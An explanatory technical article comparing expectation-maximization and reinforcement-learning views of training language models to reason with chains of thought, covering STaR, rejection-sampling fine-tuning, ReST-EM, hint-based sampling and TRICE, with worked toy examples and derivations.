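# Training chain-of-thought reasoning: latent-variable inference and reinforcement learning compared

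## What does it mean to treat reasoning as a hidden variable, or as a series of actions?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Such models solve many mathematical, logical and common-sense problems more accurately when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought, a rationale or a reasoning trace. Training a model to imitate good traces is ordinary supervised learning, but good traces are expensive to write by hand, while questions with known final answers are easy to find. Much of the training therefore starts from questions and answers without the reasoning traces that connect them.

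There are two standard ways to think about the reasoning trace when the data contains only the question and the answer. In statistics, the trace is a hidden variable, so one infers which traces could have led to the known answer and fits the model to those. In reinforcement learning, writing the trace is a series of actions, and training makes those actions more likely when the final answer earns a reward. Both descriptions apply to the same network and data.

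### The shared problem

Let $x$ be a question, $y$ its known correct answer and $z$ a reasoning trace. A model with parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) assigns each trace a probability $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it. A correctness check $c(z,y)$ equals 1 if the trace reaches $y$ and 0 otherwise.

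The check can be very simple. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) read the model's answer as "(a)" if the trace ends with "The answer is (a)." *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines correctness up to a task-dependent equivalence, so 0.5 and 1/2 can count as the same answer. A yes-or-no check assumes that the trace determines the answer, which Phan and colleagues defend by arguing that a good rationale should leave no doubt about its conclusion. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses a more general set-up in which the model samples a trace and then samples an answer given that trace, so a probability between 0 and 1 replaces $c(z,y)$.

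The pass rate $p$ is the probability that one sampled attempt ends in a correct answer. For example, suppose the question is "What is 15 × 12?", the known answer is 180, and the model can write only three traces.

| Trace | Working | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 × 10 = 150; 15 × 2 = 30; total 180 | 0.4 | yes |
| B | 15 × 12 = 30 × 6 = 180 | 0.1 | yes |
| C | 15 × 10 = 150; add 2; total 152 | 0.5 | no |

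The pass rate is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

### The trace as a hidden variable

On the statistical account, the dataset is incomplete: it records $x$ and $y$ but no $z$. The probability that the model gives to the recorded answer is a sum over every trace that could have produced it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, c(z,y).$$

This is the marginal likelihood. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the parameters to maximize its logarithm, averaged over the dataset. For the toy question the sum is 0.5, the same as the pass rate. The two are always equal with a yes-or-no check, because they are the same sum.

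*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* distinguishes the marginal likelihood of $y$ from the probability that the model gives $y$ immediately, without reasoning first. A model that is poor at answering immediately may still have a high marginal likelihood, because most of its reasoning traces lead to the correct answer.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a real model. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the set of traces as combinatorially large and often effectively unbounded. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ traces of just 100 tokens. Instead, one can sample traces and count how many succeed.

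Once the answer is known, some traces become more plausible and others drop out. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over traces:

$$p_\theta(z \mid x, y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, c(z,y)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

In the toy question, trace A gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, trace B gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and trace C gets 0, so the correct traces keep their four-to-one ratio.

Sampling from this distribution is harder than writing it down. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model can easily score a complete sequence of question, trace and answer, but the token-by-token probabilities needed to sample a trace *given* the answer are hard to compute. In the toy question, traces A and C both open with "15 × 10 = 150", so the model writes that opening 90% of the time, but under the posterior it should appear only 80% of the time. To correct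 this at the first token, a sampler would need to account for how often each opening fails to lead to the answer.

The classic method for incomplete data is expectation-maximization (EM). *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) presented it in general form. EM alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current parameters to compute the probability of each possible value of the missing data, given the observed data. The M-step then refits the parameters to the filled-in data, weighting each possible value by its probability.

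Dempster and colleagues give a small example in which 197 animals fall into four categories, with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model with one unknown parameter sets the expected proportions. The parameter would be easy to estimate if the first category were split into two subgroups, but nobody recorded the split. With a starting guess of 0.5, the E-step assigns 25 of the 125 animals to the second subgroup. The M-step treats that 25 as a real count and gets a new estimate, 59/97 or about 0.608. A second round gives 0.624, and within eight rounds the estimate settles at 0.6268. Dempster and colleagues proved that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but not that it always reaches the highest possible value.

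For reasoning traces, the E-step gives weight 0.8 to trace A and 0.2 to trace B, and the M-step trains the model on both in those proportions, as if a teacher had written them. If the three traces' probabilities could change freely, one round would set them to 0.8, 0.2 and 0, with a pass rate of 1. A real network uses the same parameters for every question, so one round moves the probabilities only part of the way to those values.

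With language models, the E-step is never exact. Neal and Hinton (1998) give some justification for approximating it in *A View of the EM Algorithm*. They showed that both steps maximize the same function, the E-step over the distribution of the hidden variables and the M-step over the parameters. Partial steps, such as updating the distribution of the hidden variable for a single data point, therefore still make progress on that function. In this sense, self-taught reasoning methods such as STaR, which fine-tune a model on its own reasoning traces that reach the right answer, are a rough form of EM.

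### The trace as a series of actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, moves to a new state and collects rewards along the way. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) map these terms onto text in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The transition appends that token and involves no chance. Once the text is finished, a verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether the answer is right, returns the reward.

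If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for the toy question is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which equals the pass rate. The policy is the distribution $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ from before, and the reward is the check $c(z,y)$.

This is an unusually simple reinforcement learning problem because nothing outside the model changes the situation until the text is complete. In a board game, by contrast, the opponent replies, and a robot's wheels can slip. One can also choose what counts as an action. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes a token-level formulation, in which each token is an action, from a response-level one, in which the whole response is a single action. Clay and colleagues note that the problem reduces to a contextual bandit, a one-shot choice in which the learner sees a situation, picks one option and receives a reward.

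*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) makes this point more strongly. It argues that generating tokens only builds the single option the model is choosing, and that GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this family, amounts to a form of supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples. The paper is right that a single question with a reward at the end has a bandit structure, which follows directly from the definitions. This no longer follows once a user replies mid-conversation, because the next state then depends on the user's reply. If a second model grades individual steps, there is also feedback to assign within the trace.

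### The score-function identity

To raise the expected reward by gradient ascent, one needs to know how it changes with $\theta$. The verifier is of no direct help, since a program that returns 0 or 1 has no useful derivative. The way around it takes two lines of calculus. Write $r(z)$ for the reward of trace $z$. The reward does not depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, r(z) = \sum_z r(z)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z \mid x).$$

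The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and substituting this turns the right-hand side into

$$\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, r(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x).$$

That is an average over traces sampled from the model, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate of it. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the score of the trace, the direction to move the parameters to make that trace more likely. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists the resulting estimator's names in different fields, including the score-function estimator, the likelihood-ratio method and REINFORCE.

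The score is also what supervised learning would use if $z$ were a training example. Davis and Recht (2025) emphasize in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this makes the procedure quite ordinary. With rewards of 0 and 1, the basic update is a supervised update on the model's own correct outputs.

Probabilities always sum to 1, so their total cannot change with $\theta$, and the average score over the model's own samples must be zero. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward therefore does not change the average gradient. A well-chosen baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

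To check this on the toy question, let the model's one adjustable parameter be the log-weight of trace A, with the other two weights fixed and all three probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The score is then 0.6 for trace A and −0.4 for B and C. Its average is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0, as it should be. Weighting by reward gives 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is the rate at which the pass rate grows as the parameter increases. With a baseline of 0.5, A contributes 0.12, B −0.02 and C 0.10, which still sum to 0.2. The failed trace, C, now contributes to the update even though its reward is zero.

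The hidden-variable account relies on the same calculus. Phan and colleagues derive the gradient of the log marginal likelihood as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x),$$

the average score under the posterior. Anyone who can sample from the posterior can train by maximum likelihood. (This is the gradient of $\log p$, where the expected reward is $p$ itself.)

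### Two directions of divergence

Under both accounts, training can also be described as moving the model towards a target distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural target by removing every incorrect response from the starting model's distribution and keeping the relative probabilities of the correct ones. For the toy question, that target is the posterior, with probability 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B.

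The usual measure of the gap between a target $q$ and a model $\pi$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and it gives different results in its two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{\pi(z)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_z \pi(z) \log \frac{\pi(z)}{q(z)}.$$

The first, the forward KL, averages over the target, so it grows large when the model gives very little probability to something the target includes. The second, the reverse KL, averages over the model, so it grows large when the model puts probability where the target has little or none.

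The toy model's forward KL is $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is also $-\log p$. Its reverse KL is infinite, because the model spends half its probability on trace C and the target gives C none. A model that always writes trace A has a reverse KL of only $\log(1/0.8)$, about 0.22, but its forward KL is infinite, because it never writes trace B, which has some probability under the target. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore call the forward direction mass-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. In practice, a penalty for moving away from the starting model often softens the target, so wrong traces keep a little probability and the reverse KL stays finite.

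*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links supervised fine-tuning to the forward direction and reinforcement learning with such a penalty to the reverse one.

### What each account takes as given

The hidden-variable account needs an observed answer for every question and a way to calculate that answer's likelihood under the model. Reinforcement learning instead needs a reward, which can be a matter of degree, that can be computed for any trace the model writes. The answer doesn't have to be known in advance, so a proof checker can reward a proof that no one has seen before.

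The distinction disappears in the toy question, since comparing with 180 serves both purposes. It returns when a question has many acceptable answers. If the task is to name a prime above 100, there is no single observed answer whose likelihood one could maximize. One can still maximize the log probability of being correct, but Davis and Recht observe that this is naturally read as maximum likelihood only when exactly one answer is correct. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by treating success as the observation.

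Under both accounts, training requires some correct answers. At $p = 0$, Bayes' rule divides by zero and every reward is zero. A network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but if it succeeds once in a million attempts, a batch of 16 samples will almost certainly contain only failures. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the algorithm will help.

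The connection between the two accounts long predates language models that reason. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied the relative payoff procedure, a reinforcement-learning method that Hinton proposed in 1989 and that is not based on gradient ascent. By mapping it onto a form of EM, they showed conditions under which it is guaranteed to raise the average reward even when it makes large changes to the parameters. The toy question helps show why such a mapping exists. Multiplying each trace's probability by its reward and dividing by the average reward of 0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which is the posterior.

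## How do self-taught reasoners and rejection sampling carry out expectation-maximization?

Calculating the posterior requires the probability of every trace, but sampling from it does not. Rejection sampling draws traces from the model and keeps those that reach the correct answer. In the toy question about 15 × 12, it keeps traces A and B in a ratio of four to one on average, the same as in the posterior. The kept traces are samples from the posterior, so this procedure carries out the E-step. Fine-tuning the model on them is the M-step.

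A correct trace takes $1/p$ attempts on average, which is two for the toy question but a thousand for a question the model gets right once in a thousand attempts. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they handle questions with such a small $p$.

### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loop called the Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples, which go before each question to show the model what a trace looks like. Each round has four steps.

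1. The current model writes one trace and one answer for every question. It decodes greedily, which means that it always takes the most probable next token.
2. A filter keeps the traces whose answer matches the known one.
3. For every question that the model failed, the prompt now marks the correct answer, and the model tries again. If the new trace ends in that answer, it joins the training set with the hint deleted, as if the model had found it unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
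4. Fine-tuning on the combined set starts from the original pretrained model, to avoid overfitting. The resulting model writes the traces for the next round.

Without the hints, a failed question contributes nothing to training, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. In the toy question, traces A and C share an opening, after which C is the more likely continuation (0.5 against 0.4). Greedy decoding therefore always writes trace C and gets the wrong answer, 152, even though half of all sampled attempts would be right, so only the hint can bring this question into the training set.

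The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In one task, the model added two whole numbers of up to five digits, with a trace recording each digit and carry. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of the sums right, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 examples without traces. The other two tasks were five-option questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and grade-school word problems (GSM8K).

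| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the self-taught reasoner nearly matched a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. The GSM8K scores are now only of historical interest.

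How much the hints helped depended on the task. In arithmetic, a single round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model had to become good at each length before it made progress on the next. On CommonsenseQA, hinted traces added 8.5% of the training questions to the 78.2% that the model solved unaided. On GSM8K they added 0.5%, and even that gain is hard to attribute to the hints because the run with hints also had ten more rounds.

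Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, as another way to solve the remaining questions. It made the models worse. More traces reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the traces degenerated into nonsense. The loop also needs a model that can already reason a little. It failed to improve GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

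### Policy gradient or biased EM?

Zelikman and colleagues justified STaR as an approximate policy gradient, in which the filter acts as a reward of 0 or 1 in the score-function formula. STaR departs from that formula by decoding greedily, which makes the estimate less noisy but biases which traces are explored, and by taking many gradient steps on the same batch.

For traces that the model has just sampled, the match is exact up to a scale factor. Suppose $N_+$ of $N$ samples are correct, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ be the supervised loss, the average negative log probability of the correct ones. As *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows, the REINFORCE estimate is then

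$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta J} = -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. The equality holds for the first step only, since after that the model has changed and the samples are no longer its own.

Phan and colleagues later interpreted the same loop as a biased form of EM with a sampled E-step. In the toy question, an unbiased E-step would return trace B one time in five, whereas greedy decoding always returns the same trace. If the model fails even with the hint, the loop drops the question for that round, so training underweights difficult questions. Each round also makes many passes over one fixed set of traces, so the model can memorize them.

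"Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference" found signs of all this when it ran STaR as a baseline for its own sampler, TRICE. The experiments used PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed in front of the input. On 19 of the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the final training loss per trace fell below 0.01. At a loss that low, the model reproduces its training traces almost word for word, so greedy decoding would return the same traces in the next round. At the end of training, STaR still had no correct trace for 8.4% of the BIG-Bench Hard training questions and 19.8% of the GSM8K training questions. Plain rejection sampling reached 77.9% on the GSM8K test, compared with 53.5% for STaR.

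STaR is probably not as weak in general as that gap suggests, because the comparison trained only a few input vectors rather than the whole network, and most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks had only 150 training questions. Still, one would expect greedy decoding to lead the model to memorize one trace per question, and the obvious remedy is to sample traces instead.

Later variants of STaR have mostly done so, and *AdaSTaR* (2025) divides them into those that restart from the base model each round, as the original did, and those that continue training the latest model. The original loop remains a standard point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main iterative baseline and describes it as often harming calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

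### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, dropped the hints and the repeated rounds and drew many more samples. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each of these models then generated 100 solutions to every training question at a temperature of 0.7. A program discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation and, from the rest, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They added these solutions to the human-written ones and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the whole set. In EM terms, the sampling and filtering are one E-step, and the final fine-tuning is one M-step.

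| Model | Human solutions only (%) | With sampled solutions (%) | Correct solutions per question | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model, at 33B parameters, found more correct solutions than the smaller models, but training on them did not improve its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because the model had overfitted the training questions and kept writing the same few solutions. Results from pooling several models' solutions support this explanation. Training on the pooled set raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 49.3% and also improved the 33B model.

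Both deduplication and pooling depart from EM. Deduplication would make traces A and B count equally instead of four to one, and pooling makes the M-step fit the model to a mixture of several models' posteriors. Neither change did any harm here. Training on deduplicated data took much less time than training on the full set and gave better results for three of the four models compared. An exact E-step may therefore be the wrong target when the goal is accuracy on new questions.

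Rejection sampling is still in use. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines it the same way, as sampling several attempts and keeping only those with correct final answers, and objects that this discards everything a model could learn from the failed attempts. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), fine-tuning a 7B model on all eligible correct traces brought it to 60.1% on easy and medium problems with one random seed and 55.7% with another. On hard problems, results varied by 4 to 8 points depending on the training and data seeds, which is more than many of the differences between methods in this literature.

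### ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) made the link to EM explicit and ran the loop on larger models. Its derivation treats success as the observation and the model's whole output as the hidden variable. With a yes-or-no reward, the E-step is the same filter as before.

The E-step samples 32 solutions per problem for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 for APPS, a set of programming problems. It keeps the MATH solutions that match the known answer and the APPS solutions that pass the test cases. The training set includes at most 10 solutions per problem, because otherwise easy problems would supply most of the data. The M-step fine-tunes the base model on this set, and the fine-tuned model then generates the next training set.

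The main practical advantage of EM is that it separates sampling from fitting. In standard reinforcement learning, every update changes the model, and the next batch has to come from the changed model. Singh and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of compute for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. In EM, the E-step uses the old parameters by definition, so one can generate a whole dataset, store it and then run ordinary supervised training.

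The drawback is that the traces grow stale as training proceeds. One experiment suggests that fresh samples help a little. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3% on MATH, while ordinary rounds reached 41.0% after the second and 41.9% after the third.

The method improved the largest PaLM 2 model more than a smaller one, by 6.34 points versus 5.94 on MATH and 6.4 versus 5.6 on APPS. Yuan and colleagues saw the opposite trend on GSM8K, where the biggest model gained least. The difference may be due to MATH and APPS having harder problems, since a model that already answers its training questions correctly in 89 of 100 attempts has little left to learn from them.

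Model-written solutions also beat human-written ones in a comparison that used exactly one solution for each of about 5,000 questions. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would write anyway.

Accuracy on the training problems kept rising with more rounds, but on APPS the second round lowered test accuracy, probably because the model had overfitted a training set of only 2,342 problems. Starting each round from the base model helped on HumanEval, a programming test that neither method used for training. The earlier method ReST, which continues from the latest model, did substantially worse on that test, though about as well on APPS.

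### Why one filtered step helps

There is a short argument that fine-tuning on correct samples should raise the pass rate. Let $\pi_k$ be the model that wrote the traces, $p_k$ its pass rate on a question, and $q_k$ its posterior over traces. Define

$$G(\theta) = \sum_z q_k(z)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_k(z \mid x)}.$$

This is the average increase in the log probability of the correct traces. It is zero before training. Since $\pi_k$ is fixed, increasing this average is exactly the objective of supervised fine-tuning on the kept traces.

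By Bayes' rule, $\pi_k(z \mid x)\,c(z,y) = p_k\,q_k(z)$. Substituting this into the sum for the new pass rate gives

$$p_\theta = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,c(z,y) = p_k \sum_z q_k(z)\,u(z), \qquad u(z) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_k(z \mid x)}.$$

Two inequalities now give two lower bounds. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log p_\theta \;\ge\; \log p_k + G(\theta).$$

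This is the EM bound, a case of the evidence lower bound or ELBO, a computable quantity that never exceeds the log marginal likelihood. The other inequality is $u \ge 1 + \log u$, which holds for every positive $u$. Applied to each term of the sum, it gives

$$p_\theta \;\ge\; p_k\,\bigl(1 + G(\theta)\bigr).$$

Both bounds are exact at the starting point, where $G = 0$. Any update that makes $G$ positive therefore raises the pass rate, whether the objective is $p$ or $\log p$.

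Suppose a training step moves the toy probabilities from 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Then $G = 0.8 \log 1.5 + 0.2 \log 1 \approx 0.324$. The EM bound, which is on $\log p$, guarantees a pass rate of at least $0.5\,e^{0.324} \approx 0.692$, and the bound on $p$ guarantees 0.662. The true value is 0.7. For a single question, the EM bound is at least as tight because $e^G \ge 1 + G$. Over a whole dataset, only the bound on $p$ multiplies each question's $G$ by its pass rate, so maximizing the two bounds can lead to different updates.

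Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, prove a more general form of the second bound, in which the traces come from any sampling distribution $q$:

$$p_\theta \;\ge\; \sum_z q(z)\,c(z,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + C.$$

The constant $C$ depends on $q$ but not on $\theta$. It cannot be ignored when judging how good the bound is, because log probabilities are never positive, so without $C$ the inequality would guarantee only that the pass rate exceeds some negative number.

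This view also explains why filtered fine-tuning is rarely unstable. The objective sums the log-probabilities of correct traces only, with positive weights, so it can never rise above zero. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), this upper limit keeps STaR, ReST and ReST-EM stable. The EM lower bound, however, becomes loose as the model moves away from the one that wrote the traces. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how Qin and Springenberg address this by reweighting the training data by the ratio of the current model's probabilities to those of a reference model.

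The guarantee covers only the training questions, so it is consistent with the falling test scores on APPS. It assumes the full average over the posterior, whereas a real run uses only a handful of samples. When a method restarts from the base model, the guarantee also requires the new model to reach a higher $G$ than the one it replaces, which a short fine-tuning run may not achieve.

The guarantee is weaker still when $q$ comes from a prompt that includes the answer as a hint. The bound then no longer touches the true pass rate at the starting point, so raising the bound need not raise the pass rate. Suppose the hint always leads the model to trace B. Training on B could move the toy probabilities to 0.15, 0.3 and 0.55. The log probability of the training data would rise from $\log 0.1$ to $\log 0.3$, but the pass rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.45. Only experiments can show whether something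 like this happens in practice.

### Hints for every question

Lee and colleagues tested it by varying only the sampling scheme. Their algorithm, filtered EM, uses the scheme to draw one trace per question, discards the trace if its answer is wrong, and fine-tunes on the rest. Rejection sampling makes up to $M$ unaided attempts. STaR makes one unaided attempt and then one with a hint. Prompt posterior sampling (PPS) makes only a hinted attempt.

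The first version of the study, from December 2025, used multiple-choice questions and two models with 3 billion parameters. PPS performed best throughout. The 2026 revision switched to tasks in which the model acts as a judge and predicts a human rating. The two datasets are HelpSteer2, with AI assistants' responses scored from 0 to 4, and Summarize from Feedback, with summaries scored from 1 to 7. The revision covers five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the standard training set has 2,000 items. The best test accuracies (in percent) for the 3B Qwen model on HelpSteer2 were as follows.

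| Rating to predict | Before training | Rejection, M = 1 | Rejection, M = 5 | STaR | PPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30.4 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| Correctness | 28.3 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| Coherence | 36.8 | 34.3 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 67.6 |
| Complexity | 15.9 | 22.7 | 40.4 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| Verbosity | 23.1 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 59.0 | 59.0 |

More attempts helped rejection sampling because more training items had an accepted trace. But the share of accepted traces does not explain the whole ranking. In the multiple-choice experiments, STaR always accepted more traces than PPS because it retries every failure, but it was less accurate.

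A plausible explanation is that rejection sampling reinforces the judge's scoring bias. If a model gives most responses a 3, then most of its accepted traces are for responses that deserved a 3, and training on them strengthens the bias. Hinted traces follow the human scores much more closely. The reinforced bias would also explain why a single unaided attempt per item lowered three of the five accuracies.

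The evidence that hints beat rejection sampling is strong for correctness and coherence but weak for verbosity, where rejection sampling with five attempts nearly matched them. The evidence that PPS beats STaR is weaker. The gaps between them in the table range from almost zero to 4.8 points, and with 1,000 training items STaR scored higher on three of the five ratings. But PPS kept its lead under two other wordings of the hint, and it needs only one sample per item.

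Lee and colleagues expect less gain in hard mathematics, which is consistent with earlier results. In STaR, hints added only half a percent of the GSM8K training questions. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM because, in preliminary tests, hints led to many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. Someone who knows that a response scored 4 for coherence can usually write a fair justification of that score, but knowing the answer to a competition problem helps much less with the derivation.

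## Can the hidden reasoning be sampled correctly without a second model?

Rejection sampling is slow on difficult questions, and its samples go out of date once the model changes. One solution is to train a second model that proposes traces leading to the known answer. In 2023, Phan and colleagues introduced TRICE (Tuning Rationales with Independence-Chain Expectation-maximization), which avoids the extra computation of a second model. Each time a question comes up in training, TRICE makes one new attempt at it and, if the attempt fails, reuses the most recent correct trace.

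### One posterior sample is enough for a gradient

TRICE maximizes the log marginal likelihood directly, by following its gradient, the average score under the posterior. The derivative of a logarithm shows where that formula comes from:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_z c(z,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \sum_z \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,c(z,y)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x).$$

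The second equality again uses $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The fraction on the right is the posterior, so the score of a single posterior sample is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. In the toy question, traces A and B have scores of 0.6 and −0.4, so the gradient is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

### The memory and the acceptance rule

TRICE keeps a memory with one trace for each question. Training goes as follows.

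1. Fill the memory with one sampled trace per question. For the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Phan and colleagues showed the model the answer at this stage. For GSM8K they did not, because hinted traces led to slower training and worse results.
2. Pick a batch of questions, and let the current model write one new trace for each, without a hint.
3. If the new trace reaches the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored trace stays.
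4. Average the scores of the correct traces now in memory for this batch, and update the model.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution by making repeated random changes to a current state. The Metropolis-Hastings rule proposes a new state and accepts it with a probability chosen so that the target distribution stays the same from step to step. When the proposal does not depend on the current state, the procedure is called an independence sampler. If $r$ is the proposal distribution, $z$ the stored trace and $\tilde z$ the new one, the acceptance probability is

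$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde z \mid x)\,c(\tilde z,y)\,/\,r(\tilde z)}{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,c(z,y)\,/\,r(z)}\right\}.$$

TRICE proposes traces from the model itself, so $r = \pi_\theta$. The model probabilities cancel, and the acceptance probability becomes $\min\{1,\, c(\tilde z,y)/c(z,y)\}$. If the stored trace is correct, this equals 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for an incorrect one. If both traces are wrong, the ratio is 0/0 and TRICE rejects the proposal. TRICE therefore accepts a proposal only if it is correct, and always accepts a correct one.

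This update preserves the posterior. Suppose the stored trace is already a posterior sample. With probability $p$, a correct attempt replaces it, and that attempt is also a posterior sample. Otherwise, the stored trace stays.

If the chain starts somewhere else, it approaches the posterior at a rate set by $p$. If the memory for the toy question starts with trace B, the chance that none of the first $n$ attempts has succeeded is $0.5^n$. Once one has, the stored trace is a posterior sample. The probability of finding A in memory is therefore 0.4 after one attempt, 0.7 after three and 0.775 after five, and it approaches 0.8. *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* (Wang, 2020) proves that the distance to the target shrinks at the rate $(1 - 1/w^*)^n$ for any such sampler, where $w^*$ is the largest ratio of target to proposal probability. Here that ratio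 is $1/p$ for every correct trace, so the rate is $(1-p)^n$.

The rule also works when the trace does not fully determine the answer. The acceptance probability is then the answer's probability under the new trace divided by its probability under the stored one, capped at 1. For example, if the answer has probability 0.2 under the new trace and 0.5 under the stored one, the new trace is accepted with probability 0.4.

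### Slow chains and unsolved questions

A question with pass rate $p$ is attempted $1/p$ times on average between accepted updates, and most training steps don't include it. The GSM8K run took 5,000 steps with 128 questions each from a training set of 7,473, so each question came up about 86 times. A question whose pass rate stayed at 1% would have had a 42% chance of getting no accepted update in the entire run.

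Wang's rate assumes a fixed model, but in TRICE the model changes after every step, and the posterior changes with it. Suppose only two traces lead to the right answer to a difficult question, and the model samples trace A with probability 0.004 and trace B with probability 0.001. The posterior is then 80% A. If training on other questions raises B to 0.004, the posterior becomes 50% A, but the memory still holds A with a probability close to 80% until a new attempt succeeds. That now takes 125 attempts on average, and until then the gradient estimate is biased towards A. Repeated training on A also makes A more likely, which can reinforce the error.

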